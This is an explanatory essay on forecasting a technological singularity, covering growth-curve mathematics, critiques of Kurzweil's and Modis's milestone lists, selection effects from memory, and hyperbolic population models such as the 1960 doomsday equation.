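# Forecasting a Technological Singularity: Extrapolation, Selection Effects and Standards of Evidence

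## What is being predicted, and the curves used to predict it

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast that past patterns no longer help predict what comes next. *Welcome to the singularity* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports that several technology executives said in 2026 that it had begun: Elon Musk in January, OpenAI's Sam Altman in July, the founders of the payments company Stripe in August, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in October. Stripe's founders (2026) told investors that they had been operating on that belief since January.

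The forecasts are much older than these statements. People have usually made them by extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it beyond the data. They have done this with lists of historical milestones, world population, economic output, the speed of computers and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. To check such a forecast, one must know which event the forecaster means and what shape of curve leads to it.

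### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Later writers used the word for different claims.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. For him, the singularity is the stretch of that curve where change becomes so rapid that it amounts to a rupture in history. This is a claim about a trend, so data on the trend are direct evidence for or against it.

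Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. He wrote that once minds smarter than ours exist, "our models must be discarded". He did not count rapid progress alone as a singularity. If superhuman intelligence never arrived, he expected only a glut of new technology that society would never properly absorb.

A third meaning comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate.

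The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these three ideas in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. A forecast that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong version of Vinge's idea, that nobody can predict anything beyond that point. It also contradicts the strong version of Good's idea, that progress would outpace the old curve as soon as machines took over the work. A perfectly smooth exponential through the whole century would therefore be evidence against an intelligence explosion.

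In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in use. He argued that studies charting the rate of change over history presuppose a process already under way, so their data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. In Good's intelligence explosion, for example, the feedback starts only when machines can do the design work, so the earlier record could look the same whether or not an explosion is coming. Sandberg's objection has less force against measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research, since these concern the feedback itself.

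The executives of 2026 did not all mean the same thing by "singularity" either. The founders of Stripe set aside "millenarian forecasts" and said they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms, which is a claim about accelerating change. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported Altman's claim that AI can now improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. Musk called the singularity a point of no return and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole (LaPresse, 2026). Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, described AI speeding up science until humans struggle to keep pace, and quoted Vinge. Data on new companies could confirm the Stripe founders' claim without supporting or refuting Altman's.

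### Four growth curves

N is the quantity the forecaster measures, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. N₀ is the starting value of N.

- Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: dN/dt = a, so N = N₀ + at. Someone who puts the same sum under the mattress each month has linear savings.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: dN/dt = rN, so N = N₀e^(rt). The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. Savings at 7 percent compound interest double roughly every ten years.
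- Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking: dN/dt = kN², so N = 1/(k(t* − t)). It is like a bank account whose interest rate rises in proportion to the balance. The curve reaches infinity at the date t*, the critical date.
- Logistic growth, or an S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), so N = K/(1 + Ce^(−rt)), where the starting value fixes the constant C. A rumor in a school spreads this way, quickly until most pupils have heard it.

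All four quantities in the table start at about 1 and reach about 2 after ten years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.85 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | no value | 13.8 |
| 80 | 9 | 256 | no value | 71.9 |

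Someone with measurements from years 0 and 10 alone could fit any of the four.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no knee, although Kurzweil wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The point where the curve seems to take off depends on how many years the graph covers. On a graph ten centimeters high that covers years 0 to 100, the quantity in the table that doubles every ten years ends at 1,024. The line is 3 millimeters above the axis at year 50 and a little over a centimeter above it at year 70, and it seems to take off somewhere around there. On a graph of the same height that covers years 0 to 200, the top is about a million, the value at year 100 is a tenth of a millimeter above the axis, and the curve seems to take off at about year 170.

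The bend appears near the right-hand edge of the graph, whatever year the graph ends. Because e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), moving s years along the curve multiplies every height by the same number, e^(rs), and rescaling the vertical axis cancels this out. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the exponential is a straight line with no bend.

Anyone who plots an exponential up to their own time will see a flat past and a steep recent rise, whether that time is year 100 or year 200, so the shape of the curve is no evidence that the present is special.

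In 2001, Kurzweil described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but acknowledged that the curve has no discontinuity and that its growth rates stay finite. One date on an exponential curve can matter more than another only by comparison with something outside the curve. In the old story Kurzweil uses as an illustration, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The emperor starts to take notice around the middle of the board, when the debt has reached about four billion grains, or one large field's worth. The number of grains still doubles with each square, but the debt has grown relative to the emperor's fields. A forecaster who picks out the year when computers match the human brain is also using an outside threshold, and needs separate evidence about brains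 to defend it.

### What infinity in a fitted curve means

A hyperbolic curve does have a special date built into it. The starting assumption is dN/dt = kN², which makes the percentage growth rate equal to kN: the bigger the quantity, the faster it grows in percentage terms. Divide both sides by N²:

(1/N²) × dN/dt = k

The left side is the speed at which 1/N falls. So 1/N falls by the same amount k every year, along a straight line, and a falling straight line has to reach zero. If t* is the date when it does, then 1/N = k(t* − t), and turning both sides upside down gives

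N = 1/(k(t* − t)).

As 1/N goes to zero, N goes to infinity. In the table, k is 0.05 and t* is year 20. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 20, so the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and infinitely many fit before then.

No population, economy or computer can be infinitely large, so the equation must stop describing its subject by the critical date t*, and it may stop much sooner. Growth might then level off, collapse or settle into some new pattern, and the equation cannot show which. Sandberg compares the case with gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories cease to apply, and the theories work well elsewhere. A hyperbolic curve may likewise describe earlier growth accurately, so the impossibility of infinity is not enough reason to reject the fit. But because t*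 is only the date by which the model must break down, it is a mistake to read it as the predicted date of an event.

The critical date is also very sensitive to the assumed form of the feedback. Sandberg discusses the more general equation dN/dt = gN^φ, in which the exponent φ sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. With φ = 1 growth is exponential and there is no critical date. Any value over 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbola above. If the quantity now grows at a rate ρ, the time left until the critical date is 1/((φ − 1)ρ). At 7 percent a year, that is about 14 years for φ = 2, 143 years for φ = 1.1 and 1,400 years for φ = 1.01. Sandberg's most solid finding is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, but a forecaster who gets the exponent wrong by a tenth can be wrong about the date by more than a century.

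Growth can be faster than exponential without having a critical date. Kurzweil claims "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and such a curve is finite at every date. His model stays finite because it assumes that the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, however much knowledge grows. Sandberg questions this assumption. If more knowledge also meant more resources, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, as the hyperbola does.

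### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that needs matter and energy cannot stay exponential forever. Sandberg points out that even a civilization spreading at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outruns a cube. He thinks a ceiling is less obvious for knowledge or culture. In practice, a ceiling is hard to forecast because a logistic curve gives almost no sign of it in advance.

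Follow a logistic curve back in time, to where it lies far below the ceiling, and it merges with an exponential. Call this the matching exponential, E. In the formula for the logistic curve the term Ce^(−rt) is equal to K/E, so N = K/(1 + K/E), which is the same as N = E/(1 + E/K). Rearranging gives

(E − N)/E = N/K.

The left side is how far the logistic curve has fallen below its matching exponential, as a fraction of the exponential. The right side is the fraction of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The two are exactly equal, so a technology at 1 percent of its ceiling is 1 percent below the exponential, and one at 10 percent is 10 percent below. The gap doesn't reach 50 percent until the technology is halfway to its ceiling.

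A gap of 1 percent is too small to detect given the errors in almost any historical series. The forecaster also doesn't have the matching exponential and must fit one to the data. The fitted curve will grow a little more slowly than the matching one, which hides part of the gap.

The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate, because raising K in the table from 100 to 10,000 moves the logistic value at year 20 only from 3.85 to 3.998. But a ceiling a hundred times higher delays the leveling-off by less than seven doublings, or about 66 years at this pace. Someone who is sure that a limit exists and has a rough idea of its height can therefore still date the slowdown to within some decades.

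In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answers the objection that every technology levels off. He describes the history of computing as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. When one technology runs out, another takes over, and the overall trend stays exponential. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that progress ends when a single technology does. But it makes the forecast depend on a successor arriving in time, and the data on past successions contain nothing about the next one.

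### Selection effects, out-of-sample tests and priors

The same exchange on Edge began when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points. Lanier was asking about a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people choose, remember or keep data is related to the result. For example, old houses seem better built than new ones partly because the bad old ones have fallen down. Stripe's founders noted a selection effect in their own figures, which show businesses that use Stripe growing much faster than the economy as a whole. Part of the reason is that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Selection can also affect the choice of curve. Sandberg notes that people who expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting models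 that contain one.

An out-of-sample test checks a forecasting method against data the forecaster did not use to fit it. If a child grows six centimeters a year between the ages of five and ten, a straight line fits the measurements very well, but extending it predicts a height of more than two and a half meters at age thirty. A measurement at age twenty would reveal the error, which can't be detected from how well the line fits the childhood data.

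A prior probability is the probability someone assigns to a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. If a neighbor says there is a horse in the street, most people will believe it if they live next to a riding school but will want to check if they live in the middle of a city, even if the neighbor is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, two people can reason correctly from the same chart of AI progress and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming, because they started with different prior probabilities.

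## Lists of historical milestones and how they are chosen

The longest-range forecasts of a singularity start from lists of turning points in the past, from the origin of life to the computer. A forecaster measures the time between successive events and finds that the intervals get shorter toward the present. There is no standard measure of whether the invention of writing mattered more than the steam engine, so someone has to choose which events to list, and that choice leaves a lot of room for selection effects.

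### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

The best-known chart of this kind is "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each dot is an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Agriculture, for example, is at about 10,000 years on the horizontal axis and several thousand on the vertical axis, which is the time from farming to the wheel. The telephone is at a little over a hundred years on the horizontal axis and a few decades on the vertical axis, which is the time from the telephone to the computer. Both axes are logarithmic, and the dots fall close to a straight line.

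The line drops about tenfold in height for each tenfold decrease in age. The wait after an event is therefore a roughly fixed share of the event's age, around half in the two examples.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found three versions of the chart in the book. He could not trace the data behind the first log-log version, which critics later argued about, so he could not check it event by event. Another version uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, who published his dates.

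### Modis's canonical milestones

Modis began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics said the choice of events might be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he pooled thirteen lists, the last of which was his own. The others included timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a list that the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for Modis, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year.

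Together the lists had 302 entries, many of them for the same event under different dates. Dates for the big bang ranged from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis sorted the entries into time buckets that get wider the further back they lie, and chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone, for a total of 28. Milestone 6 includes the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the first trees and the first reptiles. Milestone 24 is the Renaissance, with the printing press and the discovery of the New World, and milestone 28 is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

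To turn dates into a growth curve, Modis needed a measure of how much each milestone changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. It follows that

change = constant / (years to the next milestone).

Modis defines the "change" due to a milestone, also called complexity, as the inverse of the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts for ten times as much change as one followed by a 500-year gap. These values are based only on the gaps, and nobody measured how much change a milestone such as the printing press caused.

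Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone, plotted against the milestone's number rather than the calendar year. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings roughly 2.1 times as much change as the one before. In the logistic fit, the change per milestone follows a bell curve, the slope of an S-curve. This bell curve rises just as the exponential does for most of history and peaks in the 1990s. Modis reported confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic fit and 30 percent for the exponential. These are goodness-of-fit scores, not the odds that each curve is right. Each is the chance of seeing at least as much scatter as the data show if the curve were right, and neither is low enough to reject its curve.

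The forecasts differ enormously all the same. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gave these dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

If each milestone brings 2.1 times as much change as the last, each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous one. Infinitely many milestones then fit before a fixed date, as the doublings of a hyperbolic curve do. The growth Modis calls exponential is therefore exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time. His fit implies a new milestone every six days by 2022 and reaches its critical date less than a year later.

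Modis chose the logistic curve partly for how well it fit the data and partly on common sense. Because the curve is symmetrical, he also concluded, from only 28 dates, that the universe is about halfway through its life.

The two curves diverge only in the last few centuries, where the data are thinnest. Of the thirteen lists, only Sagan's and Modis's own reach into the twentieth century, and Sagan's calendar format distorts the spacing of recent events. Some clusters, including those of the last hundred years, held a single entry, so Modis had no scatter from which to estimate their error. He assigned them the average error of the other clusters, a choice he calls arbitrary.

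### Korotayev's critical dates

Korotayev went back to calendar time. He borrowed a step from Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who had compiled a list of his own, and replaced each gap with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. Then he searched for the critical date that gave the best fit. For Modis's list he found

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. Two thousand years before the critical date this comes to about one milestone per millennium, and two hundred years before it to about one per century. Panov's list gave nearly the same formula, with a constant of 1.9 and a critical date of 2027. Each curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential in calendar time fits these data badly.

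Korotayev interprets the critical date, 2027 or 2029, as a turning point after which the pace of change falls, rather than as a singularity. World population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then departed from it, and he thinks that milestones are doing the same.

Korotayev doubted the exercise until he compared Modis's list of milestones with Panov's. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other, and they had no source in common. Of Panov's thirty references, eighteen were Russian works and nine were translations into Russian. Because the two lists produce the same curve, Korotayev concludes that a simple law governs the development of life and society. But between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. If different events give the same curve, its shape may depend mostly on how people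 make lists.

### Whose milestones?

The biologist PZ Myers objected that the choice of events in Kurzweil's chart is arbitrary. The chart counts mammals, primates and humans as innovations on the way to the computer. Myers pointed out that cows have similar branch points in their ancestry, so by the same reasoning the cow lineage would match the primate lineage for the first few billion years of the chart.

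Modis's list has the same slant, with entries for the first humanoids, the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans. Anyone who traces a single lineage to the present will pick finer and finer branchings, because the most recent ones separate the species from its closest relatives. A list that traced the lineage of cows would also show milestones coming closer together toward the present.

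How a compiler treats the earliest events also matters. Modis's first milestone, "Big bang and associated processes", combines the formation of the first particles and the first atomic nuclei, all within minutes. Listing these events separately would show a dramatic slowdown. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic evolution as decelerating over its first few billion years.

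Kurzweil's defense is that he plotted fifteen lists from different sources and found the acceleration in all of them, which is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his thesis. However, Modis says that Kurzweil used data Modis had collected, and that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent, though he also gives the number as thirteen in the same chapter. One list reached Modis without dates, and he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses. He says the twelve other lists heavily influenced him in both cases. The collection also included a biology professor's class assignment found on the Internet.

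Twelve compilers who never met can still share an error, just as twelve people who measure a room with the same stretched tape will agree closely and all be wrong. Pooling their lists averages out individual quirks but not shared biases. Panov's list makes a shared bibliography an unlikely explanation for the agreement between lists. But Panov and Modis finished their lists within a few years of each other, so both looked back from nearly the same date.

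Later additions have not helped much with this. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. Because they were shown his list and asked what was missing, their suggestions do not amount to an independent list. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model learns from what people have written, most of it recently, so its output reflects their point of view.

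### How memory can draw a straight line

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list of this kind in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* and then explained why readers should distrust it. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, hunters had the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture came at 128 and writing at 64. The intervals keep halving down to half a lifetime, for the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the dates fit this pattern to within about 10 percent.

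Schmidhuber, born in 1963, admitted that he had a personal interest in a date he might live to see. He then imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the milestones would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that such lists may only reflect how people allocate memory. History books give about as much space to the period between two and four lifetimes ago as to the period between four and eight, although the older period is twice as long.

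This idea can be worked out exactly. Suppose that notable events happen at a perfectly steady rate, but people keep fewer of them on their lists the further back they lie. Let T be the number of years before the present, and let c/T be the number of events per year that people keep from that distance. The number they keep between the ages T₁ and T₂ is the area under c/T, which is

c × ln(T₂/T₁).

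Only the ratio of the two ages matters, so the list has as many entries from between 10 and 30 years ago as from between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago. On average, then, each event on the list is older than the next one by the same factor, q, where q = e^(1/c). After an event of age T comes one of age T/q, and the gap between them is

T − T/q = T(1 − 1/q).

The gap is a fixed share of the age T, so log(gap) = log T + log(1 − 1/q). This is a straight line with a slope of one, like Kurzweil's.

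With q = 3 and the latest event one year ago, the list looks like this:

| Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 54 | 2/3 |
| 27 | 18 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | not yet known | |

Continuing the series from the latest event, a year ago, gives waits of 2/3 of a year, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. These add up to exactly one year, so the critical date is today, although nothing in this imaginary world has sped up.

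A list-maker working a century ago with the same habits of memory would keep events from 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 years before her own time. She would get the same gaps and the same straight line, and would conclude that the singularity had arrived. Her five events are now 101, 103, 109, 127 and 181 years in the past. A list-maker today keeps, on average, about half an event from that period, since ln(181/101)/ln 3 is 0.53, so most of the events that looked to her like a final burst of progress are no longer on the list.

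Old lists could help to separate the effects of memory from real acceleration. If history is accelerating toward a fixed date, people in different centuries should arrive at roughly the same one. If the apparent acceleration comes from memory, each should get a date close to their own time. Schmidhuber's historian is invented, but Korotayev mentions a real case. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated a critical date from human history in two ways, getting 1921 and 2025. The first is about what we would expect if memory were the cause, but the second fits real acceleration well, so one author's two results can't settle the question.

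Modis conceded in 2012 that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern in his data. He later argued that it doesn't, because people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and because his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for events that important to have been forgotten.

He is probably right that nobody will forget the steam engine, but list-makers also merge events. The Renaissance entry combines the printing press with the scientific method, and someone writing in 1650 might well have counted them separately. Modis's buckets merge events by rule. If the buckets widen in proportion to age and each yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones will also widen in proportion to age. The buckets can't fully explain the crowding, because the separate lists show it before he pools them.

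### Does the chart always point to now?

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly generalized this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium). He argued that any log-log plot of time before the present shows growth reaching infinity at time zero, which is always the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

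Kelly overstates his case. A list with one event every ten years produces a horizontal line of dots, which doesn't indicate a singularity. Franklin would not have found one in 1800 either if he had used the early part of Modis's list. The Renaissance milestone was then 339 years old, and the next milestone had come 314 years after it. That gap was more than nine-tenths of the Renaissance milestone's age, so the last dot would have stood well above the trend line. To get a singularity in 1800, Franklin would have needed a different list, full of recent events, like the one Schmidhuber gives his historian of 1525. Kelly's objection therefore works only if Schmidhuber is right that people remember recent events more fully than older ones.

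Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that a log-log plot should not be extended. As he had already told Drum, a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. In his view, a forecaster may extend a straight line if the time axis is linear and the forecaster has checked that the technology will not reach a limit. He said that the milestone charts serve only to show that acceleration has taken place, and that his forecast rests on computing trends.

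He is right about the mathematics, and Drum's example of weekly inventions does not refute him. But the chart alone cannot establish past acceleration, because events occurring at a steady rate would produce the same line if memory of older ones faded.

Modis made a broader criticism in 2012, accusing Kurzweil of a kind of pseudoscience that neglects precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. He also objected that Kurzweil judged fits by their correlation, which can be high even when the fit is poor. For example, an almost vertical straight line and an almost horizontal one correlate perfectly. In a reply that the editors printed after Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil answered that he had discussed S-curves in five sections of his book, and that his thesis concerns information technology, so Modis's examples of car accidents and economic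 output were irrelevant. He did not mention the milestone lists. Vinge, who also replied, thought the critical question was how much computation and what software it takes to produce superhuman intelligence, a question that no list of milestones could answer.

### What a freely fitted date adds

Kelly's objection does not seem to apply to Korotayev's fit, because Korotayev let the critical date vary instead of measuring time back from the present. The best-fitting date was 2029 for a list that has 2000 as the present, so the choice of axis did not determine the result.

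The choice of events could still have produced the apparent acceleration. Korotayev's formula perfectly fits imaginary events 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 years ago, with today as the best critical date. The 29-year gap between 2000 and the critical date of 2029 doesn't rule out an effect of memory either. If list-makers remember recent events better, they may include c/T events per year from T years ago, where c is a constant, which puts the critical date at the present. But they may also hesitate to include very recent events, whose importance is still unclear. If this lowers the rate to c/(T + d), the critical date moves to d years after the present.

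The 99.9 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. Each milestone is followed by one that falls between it and the present, so the gap between the two can't be longer than the first one's age. A list with one or two entries for every power of ten will lie near a straight line over the eight powers of ten from the Milky Way to the transistor, and a high score mostly reflects that. Moving the critical date by thirty years makes no visible difference to a milestone a million years old.

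Only the last few gaps between milestones determine the critical date, and they imply different dates. With Korotayev's constant, the date implied by each gap is the year of the milestone plus 2.054 times the gap.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next | Implied critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
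| Modern physics, radio, airplane | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |
| Internet | 1995 | 28, if AI in 2023 is next | 2053 |

The last row goes beyond Korotayev's data and follows Modis's later decision to count AI. The date in the row above changes from 2042 to 2032 if the Internet milestone moves to 1990, when the World Wide Web began. The predicted date also depends on the method of calculation. Panov and Korotayev used different methods on Panov's list, and Panov got 2004 while Korotayev got 2027.

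### The missing milestones

These forecasts are now old enough to test against later data. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisited his predictions with about twenty more years of data. He wrote that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic trend put the next milestone around 2033.

Accounts differ on whether the exponential trend predicted three milestones or five because the table from 2012 lists three dates up to 2018 and five up to 2021. Both figures understate how badly the forecast failed, since the table ends after five rows but the trend continues, reaching a milestone every six days by 2022. Counting smartphones, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines as milestones still leaves the actual rate far below that, though a milder acceleration is much harder to rule out.

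The logistic forecast was closer than the exponential one, but still ten years off. In 2025 Modis identified the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone. It came 28 years after the Internet, whereas the logistic trend had predicted 38 years and the exponential trend about 13. He still considered his conclusion reinforced. He fitted a new logistic curve to fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and forecast the next one for 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps to a date around 2050 and suggests that bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing might arrive together then.

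The result of the test depends heavily on the date chosen for AI. Modis dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects. Someone who dates it from the technical breakthrough could choose 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That would put AI 17 years after the Internet, much closer to the exponential forecast than to the logistic one. A 2012 date would also fit Korotayev's hyperbola, which, if it had continued, would have produced milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. In 2012, however, Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. He counted this against the exponential trend because people had recognized the importance of the Internet and nuclear energy at once.

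His list has changed in other ways. In 2012 he wrote that a woman had told him to include Facebook, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. His 2026 list gives the fourteenth milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Between 2012 and 2025 he also moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, from after the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to before it. A shift like this barely shows on a logarithmic scale, but it illustrates how much freedom a compiler has.

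That freedom matters most for the newest entries. Modis treats AI as one milestone, but the executives who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun might well want a second one for what AI systems achieved in 2025 and 2026. If a compiler added it and dated it to 2026, the change brought by AI's arrival in 2023 would be 1/3 in Modis's units, because his formula would use the three years between the two milestones. His logistic curve never rises above 0.04, so the extra entry would put the latest point at about nine times the curve's peak and ruin the case for a slowdown. Without that entry, the data can remain consistent with the predicted slowdown until 2050.

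Including the second milestone and leaving it out are both defensible today. If Schmidhuber is right that people overrate events they are living through, that is a reason to leave it out. On the other hand, Modis counted AI as a milestone within two years of the date he gives it. He published his forecast dates well in advance but never published a rule for recognizing a milestone when one arrived.

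## World population and economic output over the long run

World population and economic output are quantities, so forecasters who use them don't have to decide which historical events mattered. Several authors have fitted hyperbolic curves to one or the other and calculated a critical date. One of those dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different. They can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve whose growth rate rises with population:

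N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola N = 1/(k(t* − t)). The critical date t*, 2026.87, falls on 13 November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

Parts of the article are tongue-in-cheek. The authors extended the curve backward to a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". But they were serious about the extrapolation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they could do so to within about ten. They wanted governments to cut the birth rate by about half. Science News ran the story in November 1960 under the headline "Humanity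 to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026".

The table compares the formula's values with the actual figures. Those for 1960 and 1980 come from Kremer (1993), whose growth rates are averages for the following decade. The later figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
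| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |

For over thirty years the forecast looked too low. The mathematician Brad Willms points out, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It fell below the forecast soon afterward. But hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, and it had stopped rising in the 1960s. Someone who compared only the totals would have learned of the failure three decades late. When the date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year.

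The forecast date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. That margin covers uncertainty in fitting the curve to past population estimates, but not the possibility that population would stop following the curve, as it later did.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain how cooperation speeds up growth. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism: more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

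The model needs only a few lines of algebra. Let P be population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before, and output is A × P^α, with α less than 1. As Thomas Malthus had argued, people multiply until output per person falls to the subsistence level, m:

A × P^α / P = m, so P^(1−α) = A/m.

If technology improves by 1 percent, population therefore rises by 1/(1−α) percent. Now suppose that everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so the growth rate of A is gP, where g is a constant. The growth rate of population is gP/(1−α), which gives

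dP/dt = (g/(1−α)) × P².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth. It assumes that new ideas appear at a rate proportional to the population, and that extra output goes into raising more children rather than making everyone richer. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

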